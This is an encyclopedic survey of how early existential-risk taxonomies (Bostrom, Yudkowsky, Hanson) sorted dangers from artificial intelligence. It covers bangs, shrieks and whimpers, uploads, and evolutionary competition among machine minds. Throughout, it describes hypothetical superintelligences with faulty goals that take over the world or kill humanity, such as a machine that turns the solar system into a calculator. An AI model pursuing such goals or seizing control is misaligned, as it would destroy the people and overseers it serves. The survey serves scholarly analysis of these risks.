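# Artificial Intelligence in Taxonomies of Existential Risk before 2010

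## What the early taxonomies of existential risk were

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Between 2001 and 2008 a few writers made the first systematic attempts to sort such dangers into types. Most of them covered every threat they could think of, from asteroid impacts to engineered viruses, and had to decide where artificial intelligence (AI) belonged. One sorted only the ways an AI itself might go wrong.

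The fear of human extinction is older than the taxonomies of its possible causes. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) follow the idea of extinction through nineteenth-century poems and novels, and they identify Samuel Butler's 1863 essay *Darwin Amongst the Machines* as the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. Nuclear weapons drew scientists to the subject after 1945, and in 1979 Isaac Asimov wrote the first non-fiction book on possible ends of humanity. Existential risk became a field of study with its own definitions only in the early 2000s. Beard and Torres trace the field's first phase to transhumanism, the view that people should use new technologies to go beyond their biological limits.

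### Authors, institutions and dates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented an early version of his taxonomy in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) organisation. He then wrote an expanded version and asked in a covering note, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, whether it might become a white paper of the institute. Instead, he published it as a journal article in March 2002, while working in the philosophy department at Yale. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) set out the first taxonomy to cover the whole field.

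In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to build an AI that would stay benevolent however capable it became. He wrote the near-book-length design document for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first announced an "open commentary" draft to academics and futurists, and version 1.0 followed on 15 June 2001.

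Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Oxford University Press published on 3 July 2008. The plan for the book dates from 2004, when Cirkovic, who worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, stayed in Oxford. Bostrom had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford by the time the book appeared. Yudkowsky wrote its chapter on AI. A Korean translation of the chapter (2006) gives a draft date of 31 August 2006 and lists him at the Singularity Institute, by then in Palo Alto. Also in 2008, Alexey Turchin published a monograph in Russian, *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008), to which Bostrom contributed a piece whose title appears in English as *Parenthetical word* (2008).

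These writers read one another's work. Bostrom's article cites a draft of Yudkowsky's document, his volume contains Yudkowsky's chapter, and Bostrom's name appears in Turchin's book. When two of the texts share an idea, one writer may have taken it from the other.

None of these writers had a system to examine. Yudkowsky wrote about AI that has "advanced to the point of making real-world plans in pursuit of goals", and whatever might come after it. Bostrom and Cirkovic describe the AI chapter in their book as prospective analysis, the study of a risk that would arise only if a certain technology arrived. They concede that where data are lacking, an assessment has to rely heavily on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement, but argue that a book confined to measurable risks would leave out many of the largest ones. That is a fair reason for writing about AI in 2008, but it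 means that the AI entries in these lists record arguments that something could happen, and none rests on an actual case.

### Scope, intensity and probability

Bostrom's article begins with risks of every size and narrows them down on a grid of scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and intensity is how badly each member would fare. The grid has three levels of scope and two of intensity, and Bostrom gives examples for five of the six cells.

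| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom calls an outcome "terminal" if it annihilates the victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, a lifetime prison sentence qualifies. Even horrors such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

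Bostrom formally defined the last cell, existential risk, as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is a matter of fact, but judging whether humanity's potential has shrunk requires some view of what that potential was. Bostrom's view was transhumanist. He hoped for posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater mental and physical capacities than ours, and he counted a permanent failure to get there as an existential disaster even if people lived on in comfort. Giving up advanced technology would therefore not avoid existential disaster, since on his definition never developing it would itself be one.

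Later writers have been uneasy about combining both halves of the definition in one term. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) points out that the second half depends on assumptions about which futures are desirable, and suggests that it might be best to treat extinction risk separately. AI adds another difficulty, because a superhuman machine that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and would have come from Earth. Read literally, the first half hardly covers the case people most often have in mind, so that case has to fall under the second half.

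The third dimension is probability, which Bostrom defines as the best current subjective estimate. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because the people who ran it could not be sure. By the same standard, a machine that may prove impossible to build can still pose a risk today. Bostrom's subjective opinion is that it would be misguided to put the probability for all existential risks together below 25%.

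### The wider class of 2008

The Oxford volume covers a broader category, "global catastrophic risk". Bostrom and Cirkovic use the term, loosely by their own account, for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They exclude an event that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, but include one that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes it.

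The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and the editors deliberately leave the range between them vague. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page gives the same figures, also without drawing a line between them. Readers have tended to draw one. Baum (2009), for example, reviewing the volume, gives the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage, or more. Beard and colleagues use no such figure. In their definition, a disaster can qualify because governments and companies together cannot control it, because it does significant harm on a global scale, or because critical global systems fail.

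The volume also revises the grid. Intensity gains an "imperceptible" level for harms such as the loss of one hair, and scope gains a "trans-generational" row for harm that reaches every generation that could come to exist. "Global", which in 2002 meant the whole of humankind and its successors, means a large part of the present population in the 2008 volume. Global catastrophic risks fill the four cells that are at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity, and existential risks are an especially severe subset. The editors add that one could extend scope to a "cosmic" level and intensity to a "hellish" level for states worse than death, such as permanent and extreme slavery.

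Humanity has been able to learn from the many global catastrophes it has survived, including the Black Death, the Spanish flu and two world wars. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so Bostrom and Cirkovic conclude that humanity has to act before one happens.

### The vocabulary of machine minds

A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. These authors expected that one might come out of an *intelligence explosion*, a loop in which a system improves its own intelligence, becomes better at making improvements, and repeats the process. Yudkowsky's default case is a "seed" AI, a program built to rewrite itself. He contrasts a slow takeoff, which would last months or years, with a hard takeoff, which would reach superintelligence in weeks or hours, and tells designers to plan for the hard one. He compares this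 to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic and a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much. Planning for a hard takeoff is thus a safety margin, but he also believed that an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely course.

The self-improvement loop can also start with an *upload*, a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. Bostrom reasons that an upload would be much easier to enhance than a biological mind. Its operators could run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its architecture, and past some point it could work out further improvements by itself. If this happened suddenly, one upload might reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at roughly the same level as before.

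A lead of that size could produce a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom uses the term neutrally. His examples are a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, and he allows that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent groups and individuals.

The last pair of terms concerns a machine's goals. A *supergoal* is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is one that it pursues only because it serves another goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of a commuter who opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do the job, and does the job to make money.

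In his scheme, a subgoal gets its value from its parent goal. In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so the advantage of A is 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the outcome that A leads to becomes less attractive, so that the advantage of A shrinks to 10.06, the desirability of E falls to 8.35 even though E itself hasn't changed. A supergoal has no parent goal, so its desirability can't fall in this way.

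Bostrom's short example of a badly programmed superintelligence depends on confusing a subgoal with a supergoal. Somebody asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem. The answer is presumably a subgoal for that person, who also wants to go on living, but the machine treats it as a supergoal. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Yudkowsky's document contains nearly the same story, in which the problem is the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

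### What a taxonomy does

The early taxonomies classified risks by different criteria. Bostrom's article uses four categories (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers), based on what humanity loses. The Oxford volume groups risks by whether the harm comes from nature, unintended consequences or hostile acts. Yudkowsky classifies failures by which part of the AI's design broke down. He calls them "failures of Friendliness", after Friendly AI, his name for AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them.

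The machine that consumes the solar system can be classified by what humanity loses, as sudden extinction; by cause, as an unintended consequence, since nobody wished anyone harm; or by the part that failed, as a fault in the goals. All three descriptions are true, but they are useful to different people. An engineer can't tell from "extinction" what to build differently, while "a fault in the goals" leaves open whether anyone survives.

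The number of headings in a taxonomy is a poor measure of the number of dangers. A failure route, meaning a distinct causal path from the development of AI to catastrophe, can appear under a different name in each scheme. Two routes can also share a heading, since a machine with a mistaken goal and a machine that a terrorist sets loose might both end in sudden extinction. Some cases also have two answers, or none, to the question a scheme uses to sort risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge in their book that their division is "for convenience only" and that the placing of a risk is often fairly arbitrary.

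## How the 2002 scheme of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers sorts AI

Bostrom took the words "bang" and "whimper" from the end of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*, and all four names from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. In his article they have the following meanings:

- A *bang* is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, which may be an accident or a deliberate act of destruction.
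- In a *crunch*, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably changes, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny fraction of what was achievable.

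One can apply these definitions in order. If intelligent life suddenly dies out, the disaster is a bang. If it survives but never reaches posthumanity, the disaster is a crunch. If it does reach posthumanity, the disaster is a shriek if the posthuman world was narrow from the start, or a whimper if that world gradually lost its value.

The questions don't fit every case. Bostrom counts the conquest of a future intergalactic civilisation by hostile aliens as a whimper, because a civilisation that size would take a long time to destroy. Extinction can therefore be a whimper if it comes late and slowly enough. But the slow extinction of ordinary humans would have no category, because it would be too slow for a bang, a crunch requires human life to continue, and a whimper requires a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of human fertility, but he leaves it off his list of bangs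 because he thinks it too unlikely, and he doesn't discuss its speed.

### Where the AI entries fall

The 2002 scheme does not sort disasters by cause, so AI has no category of its own. AI entries appear in three of the four categories.

| Category | AI entries | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Badly programmed superintelligence | Deliberate or accidental misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, shutdown of a simulation we live in, engineered viruses, physics disasters, natural disease, asteroid or comet impact, runaway global warming |
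| Crunch | None | Exhausted resources, a world order that stops progress, a decline in inherited intelligence, technology that proves too difficult |
| Shriek | Takeover by an upload, flawed superintelligence, a repressive regime that controls the first superintelligence | A repressive world government that came to power in some other way |
| Whimper | Erosion of values through evolution among uploads and machine minds | Destruction by aliens |

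Each category also has an entry called "something unforeseen".

Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven bangs, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation, and just ahead of engineered viruses. Its makers might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. His example is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem.

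The first shriek, takeover by a "transcending upload", assumes that uploading comes before human-level AI. An upload that becomes far more capable than everyone else might invent new technologies or perfect nanotechnology designs, and it could stop anyone else from uploading. The posthuman world would then reflect the preferences of a single selfish mind, and in the worst case it would be "worse than worthless". This doesn't require a programming error, because the upload keeps the values it had as a human.

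Bostrom describes the second shriek, flawed superintelligence, in a single sentence. A badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given by mistake. In the third, the superintelligence may work exactly as intended, but a small group controls it and selects its goals. If it becomes powerful enough to take over the world, everyone lives under the peculiar values of its owners or designers. Whether this counts as a shriek depends on those values.

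The whimper on the list concerns competition among uploads and machine minds, in which whatever reproduces best may crowd out whatever people value.

Bostrom comes closest to an AI crunch in a note to the "something unforeseen" entry for crunches, where he considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. The printed note has "whimper" where he apparently meant "crunch". He questions whether this case could be a crunch, because the machine would have to be so limited that it did not itself count as some form of posthumanity. Otherwise the case would be a shriek. An AI crunch therefore needs a machine that is strong enough to restrain all of humanity but too limited to be posthuman. AI might also contribute to a crunch indirectly. Bostrom imagines a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, halts progress and uses advanced surveillance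 to prevent revolt. He does not mention AI there, but it could plausibly carry out the surveillance.

In another note, Bostrom considers it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war, as they try to do in popular fiction. He suspects that films make this scenario seem more realistic than it is. A film in which heroes fight off robot warriors is more fun to watch than one in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, so people may underrate the chance of sudden extinction.

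### One faulty goal, several categories

Suppose a group of hospitals builds a superintelligence and gives it the goal of reducing the number of sick people to zero. The designers also want their patients to live full lives, but leave this out of the goal.

In one version, the machine kills everyone so that no one can be sick, then switches itself off. This is a bang because intelligent life ends suddenly and by accident.

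In another version, the machine enhances human minds and bodies far beyond present levels, then keeps everyone in separate sterile rooms forever because contact spreads infection. This is a shriek, because these people are posthuman but can do almost nothing with their new abilities. Locking people up without enhancing them is also a shriek, by the rule in Bostrom's note, if the machine itself counts as posthumanity, and possibly a crunch if it does not.

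The designers made the same mistake every time, and checking the goal better before they started the machine might have prevented all three outcomes.

Splitting one cause between categories makes the risks harder to add up. Bostrom describes a "direct" way to estimate humanity's chances, which is to assign each kind of disaster a probability, add these up and subtract the total from one. The method works only if no disaster is counted twice. If there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence with faulty goals takes over, and 60% of such takeovers end in extinction, the entry under bangs should be 6% and the entry under shrieks 4%. Treating them as two separate dangers of 10% each would double the estimated risk.

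The split also means that Bostrom's ranking doesn't show how dangerous he thought a badly programmed superintelligence was overall. The scenario's fourth place among the bangs covers only the cases in which faulty programming leads to extinction, and he doesn't rank the bangs and shrieks together.

*Existential risk*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, lists "unfriendly AI" among the bangs and a "flawed friendly AI" that misinterprets our values among the shrieks. But the hospital machine misinterprets its designers' values in every version, including the one where everybody dies. Any scheme that sorts by outcome will separate cases that have the same cause. Bostrom's lists also do this with world government, which is a crunch if it halts progress before posthumanity and a shriek if it takes control afterwards.

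### Who decides what is desirable

Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, but he says some would qualify under most reasonable interpretations. That seems right for a world run for the benefit of one selfish upload. It is less clear for a world ruled by a regime with firm religious convictions, whose members might consider that world a success.

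Bostrom notes that many people alive today would like to become posthuman, or at least not to die. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies preserved most of them. On this view, the deaths of 150,000 people a day are already part of a possible existential disaster. Bostrom leaves open whether a desirable future has to meet this condition. If it does, a long delay to make a superintelligence safe would itself be the kind of disaster the delay was meant to prevent.

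The word "potential" in the definition of existential risk causes similar trouble. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) points out that an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil its potential by going back to hunting and gathering, and argues that no facts could settle such a dispute. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* calls Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian" and reports that they are still the most popular.

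### When the machine outlives its makers

In the first version of the hospital example, the machine switched itself off. If it instead keeps running, perhaps checking for microbes for another million years, an intelligent system from Earth still exists, so the outcome is not a bang under the literal definition.

Bostrom's notes make it harder to separate bangs from shrieks. In one note, he counts a superintelligence that holds humanity back as a form of posthumanity. The badly programmed superintelligence in his list of bangs has an "enormous intellectual advantage", so it should count too, which would make its takeover a shriek even if every human dies. Another note describes posthumanity as a society of enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become", which hardly fits a calculating device the size of the solar system. Bostrom needs this narrower meaning to keep the badly programmed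 superintelligence among the bangs, although his first note relies on the broader one.

Torres extends the difficulty with a case called the "Problem of Bad Extinction". Somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist, and it copies itself into a large population. The copies make themselves far more intelligent than humans, keep their extremist beliefs, and destroy humanity. They then colonise the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, on the transhumanist view of potential, has fulfilled its potential. By Bostrom's definition, no existential disaster has occurred, although Torres notes that Bostrom would certainly count this case as one. The proposed repair is to define the victims as our present population or any future population that we care about. The case then counts as an existential disaster, but the definition depends even more openly on somebody's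 values.

*Existential risks are not just about humanity* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom later defended the wording. He argued that there is no reason to think the biological species is what we have reason to value, so it need not be a catastrophe if people evolved or modified themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. Bloom and colleagues quote a similar answer about AI from the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute said that replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but it might be if the machines' quality of life were far inferior to ours.

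Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches much the same view and is more precise about what matters. From an impartial point of view, AI could replace humans without catastrophe if it had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Even machines that felt nothing might be acceptable successors if they created many other beings with good lives. One definition Greaves considers is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Adding "sentient" would repair Bostrom's category of bangs. If a machine with no experiences killed everyone, no sentient life would remain, so its takeover would count as a bang. But nobody could classify the disaster without first knowing whether the machine was conscious.

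When Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, announced an improved classification, he kept the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in his definition.

### How likely Bostrom thought these outcomes were

Bostrom ordered the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, but offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion. He later described all four lists as rough rankings. If the order of the shrieks also reflects likelihood, he thought a takeover by an upload was more likely than one by a flawed superintelligence.

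Bostrom compares the categories only loosely. A crunch seems to him much less likely than a bang, and he would look at crunches more closely if technological and economic development slowed. He gives the shrieks "substantial probability". He considers the evolutionary whimper a weighty concern for long-term strategy, but thinks future generations can deal with the threat from extraterrestrials. He ranks "something unforeseen" seventh among the bangs, ahead of natural disease and asteroids, so he thinks an unlisted danger is more likely to end intelligent life than several listed ones.

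Bostrom's one overall figure is a minimum probability of 25% for existential disaster of any kind, and he adds that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He gives no date for the disaster and no separate share for AI. By his own account, some of the general arguments he reviews before giving the figure are weak. One is that we see no signs of alien civilisations, which might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves. He concludes that we can learn little from this, because the improbable step towards a detectable civilisation may lie in our evolutionary past. So the 25% is a considered guess by someone who had thought about the subject for longer than most people. He says the subject would deserve serious attention even if the true figure were about 1%.

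### The argument for early superintelligence

Despite his strong worries about AI, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early. This advice was part of a policy he called differential technological development, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. He thought that bans on commercially valuable technologies would probably fail, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrived.

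In his view, humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. If superintelligence comes first, it can advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanorobots and an adequate defence against them. If nanotechnology comes first, it does little to make superintelligence safer.

The chance of surviving both superintelligence and nanotechnology depends on which comes first. Let *S* be the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster, *N* the chance that nanotechnology does so without a superintelligence to help prevent it, and *n* the chance that it does so with that help. If superintelligence comes first, humanity survives both with probability (1 − *S*)(1 − *n*). If nanotechnology comes first, the probability is (1 − *N*)(1 − *S*). Both expressions contain the factor (1 − *S*), so superintelligence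 should come first if *n* is smaller than *N*, however dangerous superintelligence is. With invented values of 30% for *S*, 20% for *N* and 5% for *n*, the chance of survival is 66.5% with superintelligence first and 56% with nanotechnology first.

The conclusion depends on *S* staying the same whenever superintelligence arrives. Suppose the extra time allowed researchers to reduce *S* from 30% to 10%. The chance of survival with nanotechnology first would then be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and waiting would be better. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much safer a later superintelligence would be, which cannot be determined from the general case for protective technologies.

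Bostrom's main exception is that nanotechnology might usefully come first if it is important to reach superintelligence through uploading instead of AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. But a takeover by an upload is at the top of his list of shrieks, so the uploading route would need its own defence.

### Criticism of the typology, and the gradual route

In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, the literary critics Schuster and Woods ask where the four categories come from. They can't tell whether Bostrom bases them on philosophical decree or scientific consensus, or means them as metaphors, and they see no reason why these should be the only categories. They also complain that lists let assumptions pass without argument, and that Bostrom ranks the dangers without calculating any risks. The names matter less than Schuster and Woods suggest,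 since each category has a definition that doesn't depend on the allusion to Eliot. The complaint about the ranking is fair, though Bostrom had already said he was making no firm assertions.

Schuster and Woods's more serious objection is to the threshold, which they find callous because it excludes genocides and world wars. Bostrom had anticipated part of this complaint, writing that calling a risk "endurable" does not make it acceptable or minor. He has less of an answer to their charge that his scheme turns posthumanity into an obligation. A reader who doesn't share his transhumanism has no reason to regard a future without posthumans as a disaster, and could drop the crunch category and still worry about extinction.

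Schuster and Woods also doubt that humanity will get only one chance with AI, because this assumes a machine that becomes fully functional almost overnight. Bostrom is more careful in his shrieks, where both the upload and the regime's superintelligence gain their power *if* the change is sudden. But he has no AI entry in which the change is slow and humanity never becomes posthuman.

Kasirzadeh (2024) describes such a case in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In the conventional view, which Kasirzadeh calls the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an irreversible decline. Kasirzadeh quotes Bostrom's sentence about the badly programmed superintelligence as an example. In the alternative, "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

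To illustrate the second hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to repair. A shock that a healthier society could have absorbed might then make the whole system collapse.

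Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks concerns the path to disaster, while Bostrom's categories mainly concern what is left afterwards, so "decisive" does not simply correspond to bangs or "accumulative" to whimpers. A decisive takeover could be a bang or a shriek. Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse of 2040 could not be a whimper, because no posthuman civilisation would have existed to decline. If it killed everybody, it would be a bang after a long build-up. If some people survived but never rebuilt an advanced civilisation, it would be a crunch caused by AI without superintelligence. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not try to work out how much damage would be too much, so it gives no reason to think this crunch likely. It does show that AI is absent from Bostrom's crunches because of the kind of AI he had in mind, since nothing in his definition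 of a crunch excludes it.

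## Competition among uploads and the outsourcing of minds

One slow disaster in Bostrom's 2002 lists, the evolutionary whimper, involves AI. Competition among uploads and machine minds could cause it without a badly programmed machine or a takeover. Bostrom outlined the argument in an eleven-step appendix, which he described as a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof. He developed the argument in a companion essay, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004), which had circulated in draft since May 2001.

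### The eleven steps

Bostrom begins by questioning whether evolution will continue to produce progress. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to human beings, but he argues that this single case is weak evidence of what to expect, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are.

Humans are still evolving, but too slowly for us to see much of it, mainly because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also change themselves at once if they could predict which of their traits would soon become a handicap, without waiting for competitors to displace them.

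The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Bostrom calls agents "hobbyists" if they spend some of their resources on activities that are unproductive, or less productive than they could be. Hobbyists are at a disadvantage against agents who spend everything on productive work. Humans and other primates play, presumably because play was useful to their ancestors, and we happen to value it. But the most useful activities in a posthuman economy may not be ones we value, and may not even involve consciousness.

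Bostrom then distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". Hobbyists might own a shrinking fraction of all resources, or the amount they own might fall until they die out. The outcome depends on property rights. If the law protected property almost perfectly, even over cosmic distances, only their fraction would shrink. He leaves open whether that would count as a whimper, since it depends on how much of the future goes to types that we don't regard as valuable. If property were less secure, hobbyists might well become extinct, because more efficient competitors would want the same resources.

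In the last three steps, Bostrom proposes a way out that he calls directed evolution. A society can change the conditions of competition so that hobbyists can compete, for example by taxing everybody else. But if one society subsidises its hobbyists and its rival does not, the rival eventually wins. Bostrom concludes that directed evolution may work only under a singleton, which has no rivals. If no singleton forms, and if future competition doesn't reward the activities we value, an evolutionary whimper may follow. He doesn't claim to know whether either condition will hold.

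### An illustration with two growth rates

An example with invented numbers illustrates the two senses of "outcompeted". Suppose two types of agent start with equal resources. The resources of those who only work grow by 10% each period, and those of the hobbyists grow by 9%. After *t* periods, the hobbyists own (1.09/1.10)^*t* times as much as the others. Their share of the total falls to 1% when this ratio reaches 1/99, after ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09), or about 503, periods. The hobbyists are still richer than ever in absolute terms, because their holdings keep growing by 9% a period.

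If the hobbyists also lose 10% of their holdings to expropriation each period, their growth factor becomes 1.09 × 0.90 = 0.981. Their holdings then shrink by 1.9% a period and halve about every 36 periods. Their share of the total falls to 1% after only about 40 periods, even if none of the stolen property goes to the other type.

A government can keep the two types' shares equal with a tax that takes half a percentage point of growth from the faster type and gives it to the hobbyists, so that both grow by 9.5%. But a neighbouring country that starts with the same total, has no hobbyists and collects no such tax still grows by 10%, and the taxed country falls to 1% of the combined total after about 1,009 periods. The problem the tax solved within the country thus recurs between countries, at half the speed. This is why Bostrom wants a single authority at the highest level.

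How long this takes depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, 503 periods take about five centuries, and much else could happen first. In the 2004 essay, Bostrom estimates that a population of uploads could double in days or less, so he thinks the "long run" might be quite short.

### Hanson's uploads and colonists

Bostrom cites two earlier papers by Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher who later became an economist at George Mason University. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson asked what would happen if uploads came before human-level AI. Uploads could work as soon as they existed, because a copy needs no childhood or training.

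In his main example, somebody offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. The copy would start with nothing, and perhaps in debt for its brain and body. If the lawyer thinks the copy would still find its life worth living, she may agree. Even if only a few lawyers reason this way, they will keep making copies until wages fall close to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those who remain are copies of the same person.

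Copying also changes the population's values. An upload passes on its values almost perfectly to its copies, and investors prefer to lend to people who will work hard for little, because they are more likely to repay. Hanson expected that uploads who valued life even when it was hard or short would become dominant, and that spending on "frills" that add too little to long-term productivity would disappear. Raising children would be one of the worse investments. He didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since those who copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the end too.

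Hanson was much less worried by this than Bostrom. He expected total wealth to rise, and thought ordinary people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. People who refused to copy themselves would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage", which is what happens to the hobbyists in the first version of the example above. The two writers largely agreed about what would happen to such people, but differed about how bad it would be. Bostrom counted the lost opportunity, because the faster type would use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to more meaningful purposes. Hanson compared a person who chooses many poorer copies over one richer self to a parent who accepts the expense of children.

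Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied selection to the settlement of space. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first keeps them. If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, a colony at the front of the wave of settlement, where every destination is still empty, founds *G* = *N*/*A* new colonies on average.

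If *G* were greater than 1 at the front, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther and still replace themselves. Their descendants would become the new front, so the front speeds up until *G* equals 1. If only one seed in 1,000 survives, a colony at the front launches 1,000 and has a single successor. Colonists who kept some resources for another purpose would fall behind.

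In Bostrom's summary, a race of this kind could burn up the "cosmic commons". Hanson's model is less drastic, because hurried colonists ignore resources that support only slow growth. He compares the wave of colonists to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the tree trunks mostly untouched. He concedes that slower waves might consume the rest, and that he had not considered them carefully. His aim was to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Because he assumed from the start that nobody coordinates, his model can't show whether a civilisation would manage to do so, which Hanson (2008) later treated as the deciding question.

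### Work without play, and minds without consciousness

Bostrom's 2004 essay describes two ways society could keep growing richer and more complex while losing everything of value. In one, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but give up what they enjoy. People value humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport for their own sake, and the inclination to pursue them helped our ancestors. In future, however, the fittest agents might be those who do nothing but intense, repetitive work, perhaps to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

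In his first paper, Hanson declined to predict what would happen once people could split minds into parts or merge them. "The Mindless Outsourcers" describes one possibility. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers learn to isolate a mental ability from one upload and connect it to parts of others. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so there is pressure to standardise. An upload with accounts to do can rent an arithmetic module and therefore has no reason to know arithmetic. It can also hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to scan its goals and make its personal decisions. More efficient competitors gradually displace uploads that insist on doing these things themselves.

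There might eventually be no conscious beings left. Firms and modules, some far cleverer than any human, would still trade and invent things, but no one would be there to benefit. Bostrom calls this, in a sense, an "uninhabited society". He objects to machine successors only if they have no experiences and therefore no welfare.

The scenario assumes, first, that small standardised modules are more efficient than whole minds. Bostrom admits that they may not be, because a mathematics module might have to fit its language module so closely that the best unit is still about the size of a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best design only for human neurons. The scenario also assumes that modules working together are not conscious. Bostrom supports this mainly by comparing them with companies and states, which most people think have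 no feelings beyond those of their members. But people in a company communicate by talking, whereas modules exchange signals as quickly as parts of a brain. Anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a system processes information could therefore expect at least some groups of modules to be conscious.

### Whether play and consciousness could survive

Traits that look useless have survived competition before. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can bear, so it reliably signals fitness to peahens. Human music, jokes and parties may also advertise qualities that are hard to see directly. If future minds needed such signals, play and perhaps consciousness might be adaptive.

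Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. First, many showy displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads may not reproduce sexually. Second, advanced minds may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank already trusts a statement of accounts more than a Rolex as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might make display unnecessary. Third, some costly signals have no value in themselves. Bostrom cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

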